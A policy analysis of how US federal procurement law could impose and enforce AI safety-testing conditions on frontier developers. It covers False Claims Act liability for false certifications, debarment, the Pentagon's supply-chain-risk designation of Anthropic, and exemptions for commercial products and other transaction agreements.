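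Groups representing university faculty and minority business owners challenged the more specific clause from March 2026. They argue that it violates the First Amendment and exceeds the president's power under the Procurement Act, according to Proskauer's *Trump Order Prohibiting Contractors’ “Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities” Challenged in Federal Lawsuit* (2026). On October 14 Abelson refused to block the clause while the case continues, as Wiessner (2026) reported in *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*. Abelson found that the clause prohibited only intentional discrimination that federal law already bans. Nineteen states and Washington, DC, have a separate suit in the same court, and the administration asked the judge to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*. Both cases were still pending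 in mid-October.

These rulings give a president less support for imposing safety conditions than they first appear to. The DEI clause survived this stage because it repeated an existing legal duty. No federal law requires developers to test models before release, so a safety clause would create a new duty and need its own justification. According to Wiessner, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the court had confirmed that the order covers only a contractor's work on the specific contract. If other courts limit contract conditions in the same way, a safety clause could still cover the model being sold but probably not the developer's other models.

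### How easily a later president could undo a condition

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Term in one solicitation | The agency | Leave it out next time |
| Executive order | The president | Sign another order |
| OMB memo | OMB | Issue a new memo |
| Class deviation | The agency that issued it | Rescind it |
| FAR amendment | The FAR Council | Issue another rule, normally after public comment |
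| Statute | Congress | Pass another law |

Requirements imposed without a new law can end quickly. OMB's 2024 red-teaming term lasted only eleven days. A FAR amendment is more durable, but agencies can stop using a clause through a class deviation while the FAR Council works on a replacement. Clauses in signed contracts stay in force until the agency modifies or waives them, though an administration can choose not to enforce them.

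Cancelling an order can also undo a court ruling that upheld it. The Fifth Circuit upheld Biden's minimum wage for federal contractors in February 2025, but President Trump rescinded the order within weeks. Both sides then agreed that the case was moot and that the court should vacate its opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Biden $15 Contractor Wage Case as Moot* (2025). A ruling upholding an AI testing order could be vacated in the same way, leaving no binding precedent.

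Some orders do last. President Johnson's 1965 order on affirmative action by contractors survived for almost 60 years, under presidents of both parties, before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2025 injunction against parts of Trump's DEI policy left in place both the revocation and the removal of the related clauses from the FAR, according to Littler's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Broad Attack on DEI*. FedRAMP lasted long enough for Congress to write it into law because agencies and vendors had come to rely on it. A testing requirement would be more likely to last if, like FedRAMP, it saved agencies work, and if developers had already built the tests into their release schedules.

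## How could the government penalise a vendor that breaks its safety commitments?

If a vendor breaks a safety condition, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract, and the Justice Department can sue if the vendor lied about complying. Officials can also exclude the company from new federal contracts. A fraud suit is strongest when the vendor made a precise written statement that turns out to be false. Exclusion can cost a company far more, but agencies rarely exclude large suppliers they depend on, and only a few companies make frontier models.

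### What the False Claims Act requires

The False Claims Act covers almost any request for federal money, including one made under an other transaction agreement. The government must prove four elements:

- a claim, such as an invoice
- falsity, meaning that the claim or a statement supporting it was untrue or misleading
- knowledge, meaning that the company knew this, deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly disregarded the truth
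- materiality, meaning that the falsehood could influence the decision to pay

The leading case on materiality is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for counselling by staff who lacked the required licences and supervision. The Court held that a bill can be false if an omission makes its specific claims about a service misleading.

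But the Court also called the materiality test "demanding". A requirement is not material just because the contract labels it a condition of payment or because the government had a right to refuse payment. The government's response when it learns of a violation matters more. If it pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The Court gave the example of a health contract that requires American-made staplers. A provider that uses foreign ones does not commit fraud just because the contract would let the government withhold payment.

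*United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) concerned whether pharmacy chains had knowingly submitted false claims when they reported their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes without counting widely used discounts. A lower court sided with the pharmacies because a reasonable person could have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that knowledge depends on what the company itself believed when it submitted the claim. A vendor therefore cannot escape liability with an interpretation its lawyers thought of later.

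A company found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, set in 2025 at about $14,300 to $28,600. The court may reduce the triple damages to double if the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates fully.

### Whistleblowers and the constitutional challenge

A private person can file a False Claims Act suit on the government's behalf and receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such suits would be important for enforcing AI safety conditions because often only a developer's own staff would know that it had skipped a test. The act also protects employees from retaliation, which may matter more than the reward to a well-paid AI researcher.

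In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that these suits violate the Constitution's rules for appointing federal officers. The Eleventh Circuit unanimously overturned that ruling on September 1, 2026, agreeing with several other appeals courts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). But the court sent the case back for the judge to decide whether the suits also take executive power from the president.

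Similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. The Supreme Court may eventually take up the question, since Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett have voiced concerns, as Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* notes. If the challengers won, the Justice Department could still sue, but it would have to learn of the skipped test some other way.

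Whistleblowers also depend on the government's cooperation, because it can join their suit and then ask the court to dismiss it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Polansky* (2023). An administration could try this to protect a favoured developer.

### What the cybersecurity settlements show

No court appears to have applied the act to a frontier developer's safety testing. The closest precedents are settlements with companies that failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in government work.

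| Company | Date | Amount | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Did not meet security terms in Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts |
| Guidehouse and Nan McKay | June 2024 | $11.3 million | Did not complete required security tests before launching a rent-relief website |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Did not apply required controls to systems used for defence work |
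| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Did not comply for years and reported an inaccurate score |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | Did not meet security terms in a Defense Department contract |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Reported a perfect score despite missing controls |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | About $420,000 | Did not adequately protect technical drawings |

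The Guidehouse case most closely resembles a skipped AI safety test. The two companies admitted that they had not completed the required testing, and the website exposed applicants' personal data within hours of its launch. In the other six cases, the government alleged that the company had not met its security requirements, but did not allege that anyone had stolen data. For example, it alleged that LOGZONE's missing controls "could lead to" the theft of defence information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* confirms that a company can be liable without any attack or breach. By the same reasoning, the government could act on a skipped AI test before the model harmed anyone.

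ILC's $13 million settlement, which *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak, 2026) calls a record, began with a whistleblower. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC did not admit liability and that its parent company said it had fixed the problems before settling. Because companies usually settle, courts have had few chances to decide whether a missing security control is material.

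A company that buys a contractor can also inherit the liability. Mayer Brown (2026) points out that this happened in the $8.4 million case, so a company acquiring an AI developer would have reason to check the developer's past certifications.

### A skipped test and a $10 million contract

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to an agency. The developer's safety framework lists eight tests, and the contract requires it to certify that it ran all eight before releasing the model. To meet a launch date, the developer skips the test of whether the model helps with biological weapons, then signs the certification. It sends the agency 12 monthly invoices totalling $10 million.

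Each invoice is a **claim**. If a reseller had sent the invoices, the developer could still be liable for causing the false claims.

**Falsity** is easy to prove, because the certification lists eight tests and the developer's records show only seven. The certification would still be false even if the developer ran the missing test a month later and the model passed.

The government could probably prove **knowledge** if the executive who signed had read a message about the skipped test, or had ignored repeated warnings that the records were incomplete. It would probably lose if a software error had marked the test as finished and nobody had reason to doubt it. Under *SuperValu*, the developer could not defend itself by arguing later that "ran" included a shortened version if its staff had believed at the time that it meant the full test.

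The main dispute would probably be over materiality. The government's case would be strong if the contract made the tests a condition of payment and the agency had withheld money from other vendors for similar failures. It would be weak if the agency had learned of the skipped test in March and paid every later invoice in full. The developer could also argue that a biological weapons test did not matter to an agency using the chatbot to draft letters.

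The amount owed depends mostly on how much the government lost.

| Loss that the court accepts | Tripled | Total with 12 penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.17–0.34 million |
| $250,000, an assumed cost of the test | $0.75 million | $0.92–1.09 million |
| $1 million, if the untested model was worth 10% less | $3 million | $3.17–3.34 million |
| $10 million, if it was worth nothing to the agency | $30 million | $30.17–30.34 million |

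The outcome in the last row is unlikely if staff used the chatbot all year without trouble. In a 2010 case about the contractor SAIC's false conflict-of-interest certifications, the D.C. Circuit threw out damages based on the full contract payments because the jury should have considered the value of the work the government received. The government's best argument for a full refund would be that the agency could not lawfully have bought an untested model at all.

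The total also depends on the contract's price and the number of invoices. With 500 small invoices instead of 12, the penalties alone could reach $7.2 million to $14.3 million, but triple damages on OpenAI's former offer of $1 per agency would have been $3. Even the largest total in the table is less than 0.2% of what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026, so the money alone might not deter a frontier developer. The investigation could worry a developer more, because it would let government lawyers demand internal messages about the test.

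### Why the wording of a certification matters

LOGZONE certified that it scored 110, the highest possible score on the Pentagon's security scale, but government auditors later found that its true score was negative, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). The government could compare the two scores because the scale has public scoring rules, and a certification about AI safety needs to be equally easy to check.

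| What the developer signs | What the government must show is false |
|---|---|
| "We ran all eight listed tests on this version before its release" | One test did not run on that version, or ran late |
| "We follow our safety framework" | The developer broke a specific term of the framework |
| "We make reasonable efforts to keep the model safe" | The developer's efforts were unreasonable, and it knew this |

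Fraud is hard to prove when a vendor has promised "reasonable efforts", but it can be done. Under *SuperValu*, a message from the safety team telling executives that the company's efforts fell far short could show what the company really believed. The government would have to find such a message, whereas a test that was never run is easier to prove because it leaves a gap in the records. GSA's October clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model's answers accurate, so a fraud case over that duty would be difficult unless the vendor had done almost nothing.

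A developer that sincerely promises to test future models has not lied, even if it later breaks the promise, so the agency could claim breach of contract but would have trouble proving fraud. A better clause would require the developer to sign a new statement after each release, listing the tests it had run and their dates.

A general duty to keep model weights secure would also be hard to enforce. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) predicts that the Pentagon's coming AI security rules will be "prime targets" for False Claims Act enforcement. If those rules extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), they could adopt its scored requirements, which are much easier to enforce.

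### The Energy Department's "material" label

An agency can try to settle in advance whether compliance is material. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the letter behind the department's neutrality clause, calls compliance "material". Under the clause, the vendor agrees that compliance is a condition of accepting and paying for the work.

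If a vendor materially breaks the clause, the department can give it written notice and a deadline to fix the problem at its own expense. If the vendor still does not comply, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend some of the AI's functions or record the failure in the vendor's performance history. It can also terminate the contract under its other terms. These penalties are quicker than a fraud suit, and the department does not have to prove that anyone lied.

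Under *Escobar*, the "material" label helps the government but does not bind a court. It shows that the vendor knew the department cared about the requirement, and it would make the clause harder to dismiss as boilerplate. A judge would still ask what the department did about known violations. If the department sent notices but never withheld money, the vendor could argue that the label meant little. The vendor could also point out that the letter excludes the large contracts for running the department's laboratories. The letter says research contracts raise complexities that need further guidance, but a court might see the exclusion as a sign that the department could do without the requirement.

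The clause's wording is another weakness. It requires "reasonably designed" processes and tests, some of them only "where feasible", so a vendor could often argue that it had complied. Other terms are easier to enforce, such as the requirements to describe its red-teaming before deployment if the department asks and to give advance written notice of certain changes that could affect safety. A vendor that invented a red-team exercise would be making a false factual statement. An agency that wanted to enforce a safety condition could copy the "material" label, but it should apply the label to factual requirements like these and withhold payment when a vendor fails to comply.

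### Keeping a company out of future contracts

A contracting officer can exclude a vendor from a single contract by finding that it is not "responsible", a judgement that covers the company's finances, skills, controls, performance record and integrity. A developer that had falsified test results could fail on integrity. The finding applies only to that contract, and an agency cannot lawfully keep repeating it to exclude a company without the formal debarment process.

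Debarment bars a company from new contracts across the executive branch. The FAR lists causes such as fraud, a wilful or repeated failure to perform a contract, and knowingly failing to tell the government about credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation. A developer that discovered it had made a false certification could therefore make its position worse by keeping quiet. The FAR also allows debarment for any other cause serious enough to affect a company's "present responsibility". This might cover dangerous conduct with a model the government never bought, but the developer could more easily dispute debarment on that ground.

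The process normally has four steps:

1. The agency's debarring official sends the company a notice of proposed debarment, which stops new awards at once.
2. The company has 30 days to respond.
3. If the two sides dispute important facts and there has been no conviction or civil judgment, the official holds a fact-finding hearing.
4. The official decides whether a cause is more likely than not to exist and whether debarment is necessary.

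The usual maximum is three years. If the government needs immediate protection, the official can suspend the company first, on less evidence. A suspension normally lasts up to 12 months unless legal proceedings begin. Agencies can let existing contracts continue during either kind of exclusion, but generally cannot extend them or add work.

Under the FAR, agencies may use debarment only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment". A company can therefore avoid debarment by showing that it is trustworthy now, for example because it reported the violation, dismissed those responsible and improved its controls. Many cases end in an administrative agreement, under which the company stays eligible for contracts but accepts duties such as training, regular reports and an outside monitor. For a developer that had skipped tests, an agreement could require an independent expert to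 confirm every test for the next few years, which would probably do more for safety than a ban.

An agency head can also buy from an excluded company for a compelling reason. The Defense Department's rules list examples, such as when no other company can supply the product, the need is urgent or national defence requires it. A department that relied on one frontier model for cyberdefence could easily argue that it had such a reason.

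### How large suppliers have fared

Agencies have typically debarred about a thousand companies and people a year, mostly individuals and small firms. Large suppliers more often pay a settlement or sign an agreement. In 2024 the defence company RTX agreed to pay more than $950 million over allegations that included overcharging the Pentagon and bribing a Qatari official. It accepted outside monitors and remained eligible for contracts.

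When agencies have excluded large companies, they have often waived the exclusion or ended it quickly. The Air Force suspended three Boeing space units in 2003 after the company obtained a rival's documents during a rocket competition, but it waived the suspension when it needed satellite launches. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended IBM in 2008 over its conduct in a bid and lifted the suspension about a week later. But after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the agency suspended BP for more than a year, then ended the suspension under a five-year agreement. The government could buy fuel from other companies, so excluding BP was easier than doing without satellite launches.

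### The faster exclusion used against Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic without using the debarment process, after the company refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, from 2010 and 2018. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the department invoked the rarely used 2018 act instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

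| | Ordinary debarment | Anthropic's designation |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the official | Is the company responsible enough for new contracts? | Could its products let someone sabotage or disrupt sensitive systems? |
| Chance to respond | 30 days before the final decision, though new awards stop | 30 days to appeal after the decision took effect |
| Length | Usually up to three years | No end date |
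| Reach | All executive agencies | Certain Defense Department purchases |

President Trump and Hegseth had gone further in social media posts on February 27. Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. But neither statute lets the secretary impose a ban that wide. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government accepted in court that the 2010 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the department.

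The department's stated justification was thin. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the administrative record rested on a four-page memo, which did not explain what milder measures the department had considered. Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive one of the March 3 determinations until March 19. The department reviewed its own decision and reaffirmed it in June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

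The courts disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the 2010 statute, along with the wider bans. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The department could still choose another vendor, but it could not label the company a saboteur for its views.

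On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. The majority accepted that usage restrictions could cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It held that a supply chain risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the ruling treats open contract terms like hostile acts.

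Both cases may continue. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree.

Such an exclusion can harm a company for months before a court decides whether it is lawful. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation of Anthropic, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

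The Pentagon used this power against a developer that insisted on keeping safety restrictions, not one that had broken a safety commitment. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, officials could arguably also use the power against a model that breaks into other systems, because motive would not matter. But other developers may have concluded that refusing the government's terms is riskier than testing carelessly. Tillipman observes that contractors rarely stop selling to the government and usually contest the terms instead.

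### Which penalty would a frontier developer believe?

An agency with three or four suppliers can do without one only if the others are good enough for the same work and have not failed in the same way. The second condition might not hold for safety failures. After the 2026 break-ins during tests, a rule excluding every company involved could have left agencies with few suppliers.

Anthropic's case shows that the government will sometimes exclude a leading developer anyway. Hegseth told the company in February that the department had many other vendors. But the government did not cut ties completely. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Developers have good reason to doubt that an agency would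 give up a uniquely capable model for three years over one skipped test.

Withholding payment or new orders for the affected model is a more credible penalty. The agency can keep using an older, tested version or switch to a competitor for a few weeks. The developer can end the penalty by running the test. The NSPM-11 rule on ending defence contracts is less targeted because it depends on a company's overall pattern of conduct.

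If the developer lied, a False Claims Act suit is also a credible threat, because the agency can keep buying the product while the Justice Department sues. The amount recovered may be small for a frontier developer, so officials could also debar the executive who signed a false certification, or suspend one business unit, without losing access to the company's models. An executive is likely to take the risk of personal debarment more seriously than a fine the company would pay.

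## Which contracts could be exempt from the conditions?

A carelessly drafted condition could miss most federal purchases of frontier AI. Agencies mostly buy chatbots as commercial products, which are exempt from new procurement laws by default. The Defense Department also buys AI through other transaction agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Cheap purchases, free offers, pilots and classified work create smaller gaps.

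### Why a chatbot counts as a commercial product

In federal purchasing, a commercial product or service is roughly one that companies sell or offer to the public for non-government use. Minor changes for a government customer do not alter its status. ChatGPT and Claude fit this definition easily, and so do most government editions that run the same model on separate servers.

*FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewritten text of the FAR part on commercial purchases, lets an agency head treat non-commercial products as commercial if they help defend against cyber, nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack. A hacking model that a developer sold only to the government for cyberdefence could therefore get the same exemptions as a chatbot that anyone can buy.

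The special treatment of commercial products goes back to the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which tells agencies to buy them as far as practicable. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), a contractors' association, notes that in contracts for these products the act allows only clauses that implement a law or executive order applying to commercial purchases, or that are "consistent with customary commercial practice".

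Some safety conditions might count as customary in the market. The largest developers already publish safety frameworks, so a clause requiring one would match their existing practice. But customers don't normally receive full red-team results or get a month to test a model before its release. Under the FAR text, agencies are also to rely on a vendor's own testing where practicable, and generally not to demand technical information about software that the vendor does not give the public. A testing condition would therefore require a law or an executive order.

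### What happens if a law does not mention commercial products

Suppose Congress, with chatbots in mind, passed a law that let agencies buy a frontier model only if CAISI had tested it, but the law did not mention commercial products. Under 41 U.S.C. 1906, *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercial products and commercial services*, the FAR Council would have to add the law to a list of those that do not apply to commercial purchases, unless it stated in writing that the exemption was not in the government's best interest. If the Council did nothing, a developer could petition for the exemption and would get it unless the Council made that written finding within 60 days. The law would then cover custom-built systems but not commercial chatbots.

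An administration that disliked the law could cancel most of its effect this way. Congress can prevent this by citing section 1906 in the new law and stating that the law applies anyway. The default also doesn't cover laws that carry criminal or civil penalties, so including a fine for falsifying test results might be enough.

A similar list under section 1907 covers "off-the-shelf" items, which the government buys in the same form sold to the public. Under the official lists, published as *Inapplicable Laws*, commercial contractors do not have to follow the Drug-Free Workplace Act, for example, and sellers of off-the-shelf items are exempt from part of the Buy American rules.

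An executive order can apply to commercial purchases more easily than a statute that does not mention them, because the 1994 act allows clauses that implement executive orders. This is why President Trump's clause on diversity programmes is on the FAR's list for commercial contracts. A clause based only on an OMB memo is weaker, because a senior purchasing official can waive it on the grounds that it is inconsistent with customary practice.

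The Defense Department used to list the laws and clauses that did not apply to commercial contracts. Congress changed this in December 2025, and the department must now list the defence-specific clauses that may apply, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Under the U.S. Code's *Relationship of other provisions of law to procurement of commercial products*, the department must include a clause if its underlying statute cites 10 U.S.C. 3452 and says that it applies notwithstanding that section.

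Congress also named some existing laws whose clauses must be on the list, including bans on certain semiconductors and on dealings with Chinese military companies. It did not name section 1513, the provision on securing AI, so a clause protecting model weights would probably be on the list only if the department chose to add it.

### How the FAR rewrite changed the default

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The new text on commercial purchases, released in August, removed 40 clauses and provisions, about 30% of the total, according to GovWin's *Navigating the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2025). Agencies began using it through class deviations. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* adopted it from February 1, 2026.

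Under the new text, a contracting officer may not add a clause that isn't on the FAR's list unless the agency issues a deviation or its own supplement calls for it. An officer who worries about a model's safety therefore can't add a standard testing clause on their own authority. GSA was able to add its AI clause because it issued a class deviation.

Another part of the rewrite could help spread a safety condition in GSA's contracts, because it requires agencies to use existing government-wide contracts, such as the GSA schedules, when a commercial product that meets their needs is available there.

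The FAR Council proposed the commercial text as a formal rule on September 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19, but gave no date for a final version, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). OMB (2026) describes a related proposal to review FAR rules at least every four years "to prevent future wasteful growth". If that proposal becomes final, supporters of a safety clause not required by statute would have to defend the clause again in each review.

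### Other transaction agreements

Other transaction agreements let officials and a company negotiate terms from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper". Congress gave this power to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in 1989 and later extended it to the whole Defense Department. Agreements for research fall under 10 U.S.C. 4021, and those for prototypes and the production that follows them fall under 10 U.S.C. 4022.

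The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* allows the heads of DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, the secretaries of the military departments and other officials whom the defence secretary designates to carry out prototype projects. A "prototype" can be a pilot, a demonstration or a new military use of commercial technology, so a trial of an existing chatbot could qualify.

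A project must also meet one of four conditions:

- at least one nontraditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor
- the company and the government share the cost in a specified way
- a senior purchasing official approves the project because of exceptional circumstances

A company is "nontraditional" if, in the past year, it has had no defence contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards, so even large companies can qualify. GAO counts Microsoft, which had $1.7 billion in these agreements over four years, as nontraditional. Commercial contracts are normally exempt from the accounting standards, so a frontier developer could sell the Pentagon a great deal of commercial AI and still qualify.

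Because these agreements are outside the FAR and its defence supplement, the standard clauses on CMMC and cyber incident reports do not apply, though officials can negotiate equivalents. The False Claims Act and the criminal laws on fraud still apply, and section 4022 applies the government's procurement ethics rules to prototype agreements. But fraud law punishes deception and does not create a duty to test, so it adds little if the agreement has no safety term that a company could falsely claim to meet.

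A small trial can also grow into a large purchase. Suppose the Army held a competition for a chatbot pilot with 500 users. If the pilot succeeded, the Army could give the winner a production agreement for several hundred thousand users without another competition. A 2024 amendment lets the department split this follow-on work into separate awards, according to the U.S. Code. A testing condition in the FAR would not apply at any stage.

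The department's spending on these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Prototypes accounted for 90% of the total from 2021 to 2024, but GAO found that the department could not say how many had led to production. GovSpend's *Other Transactions (OTs)* puts the government-wide total at $18.3 billion in fiscal 2025, or 2.3% of federal awards.

In March 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth made other transactions a default method for buying software. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found little change over the next two quarters and concluded that the directive "appears stillborn". Spending rose in the Air Force and Navy but fell in the Army.

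Frontier AI is a small part of this spending but an important one for safety conditions. In 2025, the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if it had spent all $800 million in one year, that would have been about 4% of the total.

### Cheap, free, trial and classified purchases

**Small purchases** could be exempt because, under 41 U.S.C. 1905, new procurement laws do not apply by default below the simplified acquisition threshold, which has been $350,000 since October 2025. At an assumed price of $30 per user per month, $350,000 would buy AI subscriptions for about 970 staff for a year. Below $15,000, enough for about 40 staff, an official can often pay with a government purchase card and no written clauses. The Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids splitting a large purchase just to use simpler procedures, but several offices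 with separate needs could each make a small purchase.

A law that applied only above a certain contract value would not cover AI sold to agencies for almost nothing. OpenAI's former price of $1 per agency was below every threshold, and in GSA's other 2025 deals, Google charged 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. GSA's terms can cover such deals whatever the price. The FAR covers purchases made with appropriated money, so it does not apply when staff use a free trial or download an open-weight model.

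OMB's rules on high-impact AI already let an agency's chief AI officer exempt small pilot programs. A similar exemption from a safety condition would be reasonable for a two-month trial with 50 users, but it would leave a serious gap if the agency kept renewing the trial or adding users.

**Classified purchases.** The FAR normally covers classified contracts, but agencies can limit competition for them and need not advertise them. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether such a contract contained a safety condition. The $808 billion total in Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026), for example, includes only unclassified spending. OMB's AI memos exclude national security systems, and NSPM-11 pushes defence and intelligence agencies to adopt new models quickly.

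### The case for keeping the exemptions

Defenders of the exemptions argue that terms found only in government contracts drive suppliers away. Companies have told GAO that they worry about losing intellectual property, waiting too long for an award and having to build a separate accounting system. The White House's procurement policy office said when it rewrote the commercial rules that agencies could drop a third of their contract requirements because these "have little to do with contract outcomes", as quoted in Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12*. Frontier developers depend little on federal sales, so they could easily decide that special terms were not worth the trouble.

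Another argument for exempting other transactions is that officials write the terms themselves, so they can fit a safety requirement to the project and make it stricter than anything in the FAR. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), a paper by MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, says wider use of these agreements would support a more commercial approach to defence purchasing.

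The argument about suppliers is strong for accounting rules and much weaker for safety tests. The leading developers give CAISI access to their models, so a testing condition would require something they already do. Congress has also treated security differently from paperwork. The fiscal 2026 defence act exempted nontraditional contractors from ten sets of requirements, all concerning accounting, pricing, property or purchasing. Commercial contracts still carry clauses on basic information security and banned foreign technology.

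The department also lacks the data to assess how well the flexible agreements work, according to GAO. Of 18 weapons programmes that used the agreements for prototypes, ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to reduce the risk of overpaying. One of the largest production agreements, worth up to $21.9 billion for a Microsoft headset, ran into technical problems, and the Army later scaled it back.

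### Drafting that would close each gap

A statute could cover all these purchases in two sentences:

*Notwithstanding sections 1905, 1906 and 1907 of title 41 and section 3452 of title 10, no agency may acquire or use a frontier model that CAISI has not tested. This applies to any contract, order, other transaction, pilot or no-cost agreement, at any price, including for national security systems.*

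The table shows the wording that closes each gap and its likely cost. The costs are estimates because no agency has tried such a rule.

| Type of purchase | Words that close the gap | Cost in speed | Effect on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial products | The citations of sections 1906, 1907 and 3452 | Small for a tested model; otherwise agencies wait for CAISI | Large developers probably stay; smaller ones may leave if tests are slow |
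| Other transactions | "other transaction" | Officials can no longer negotiate the testing term away | Some newcomers may leave |
| Small purchases | The citation of section 1905, and "at any price" | A few minutes to check a list of tested models | Sellers of untested models lose small orders |
| Free offers | "use" and "no-cost agreement" | Staff cannot try an untested model on its release day | Open-weight models may have no company willing to submit them |
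| Pilots | "pilot" | Trials of new models wait for CAISI | Little effect on developers that already work with CAISI |
| Classified purchases | "including for national security systems" | Possibly long delays, because few testers have clearances | Developers of special classified models need cleared staff for the tests |

The president could close some of these gaps without Congress. An executive order that expressly covered commercial products would satisfy the 1994 act, though it would still have to fall within the president's purchasing powers. The president could probably also direct the Defense Department to put the same condition into its other transactions, since its officials already choose the terms.

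The wording "no agency may acquire or use" also covers small purchases, because it restricts the buyer and does not depend on a contract clause. The FAR's security bans on foreign technology already work this way, applying even to purchases on a government card, which need no written clauses. CAISI could publish a list of tested AI models, and an official with a purchase card would only have to look up the model before paying.

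## How would the conditions reach a developer that has no federal contract?

An agency can use a frontier model without a contract with the company that trained it. It may buy the model inside an integrator's product, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. If the agency buys the product, it can apply the conditions to the developer through the companies in between, or refuse any model that lacks the required tests. If it downloads the model for free, there may be no contract at all, so the government would have to test the model itself.

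### Who knows about the tests, and who makes the promise

Suppose a benefits agency hires an integrator to build a tool that summarises claimants' files. The integrator builds it on a cloud company's AI service, and the cloud company licenses the model from a frontier developer.

| Company | Whom it has a contract with | What it knows about safety | What it can promise from its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
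| Integrator | The agency and the cloud company | How the finished tool behaves in trials | How it set up the tool and what filters it added |
| Cloud company | The integrator and the developer | What the developer publishes or shares privately | How it runs and protects its copy of the model |
| Developer | The cloud company | Which tests it ran, what they found and what has gone wrong since | That it tested the model, follows its framework and reports incidents |

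The integrator makes the promise to the agency, but the developer has most of the facts. If the developer skipped a test, the agency could normally enforce the contract only against the integrator. The integrator would then have to pursue the cloud company, which would have to pursue the developer. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) points out that some AI providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

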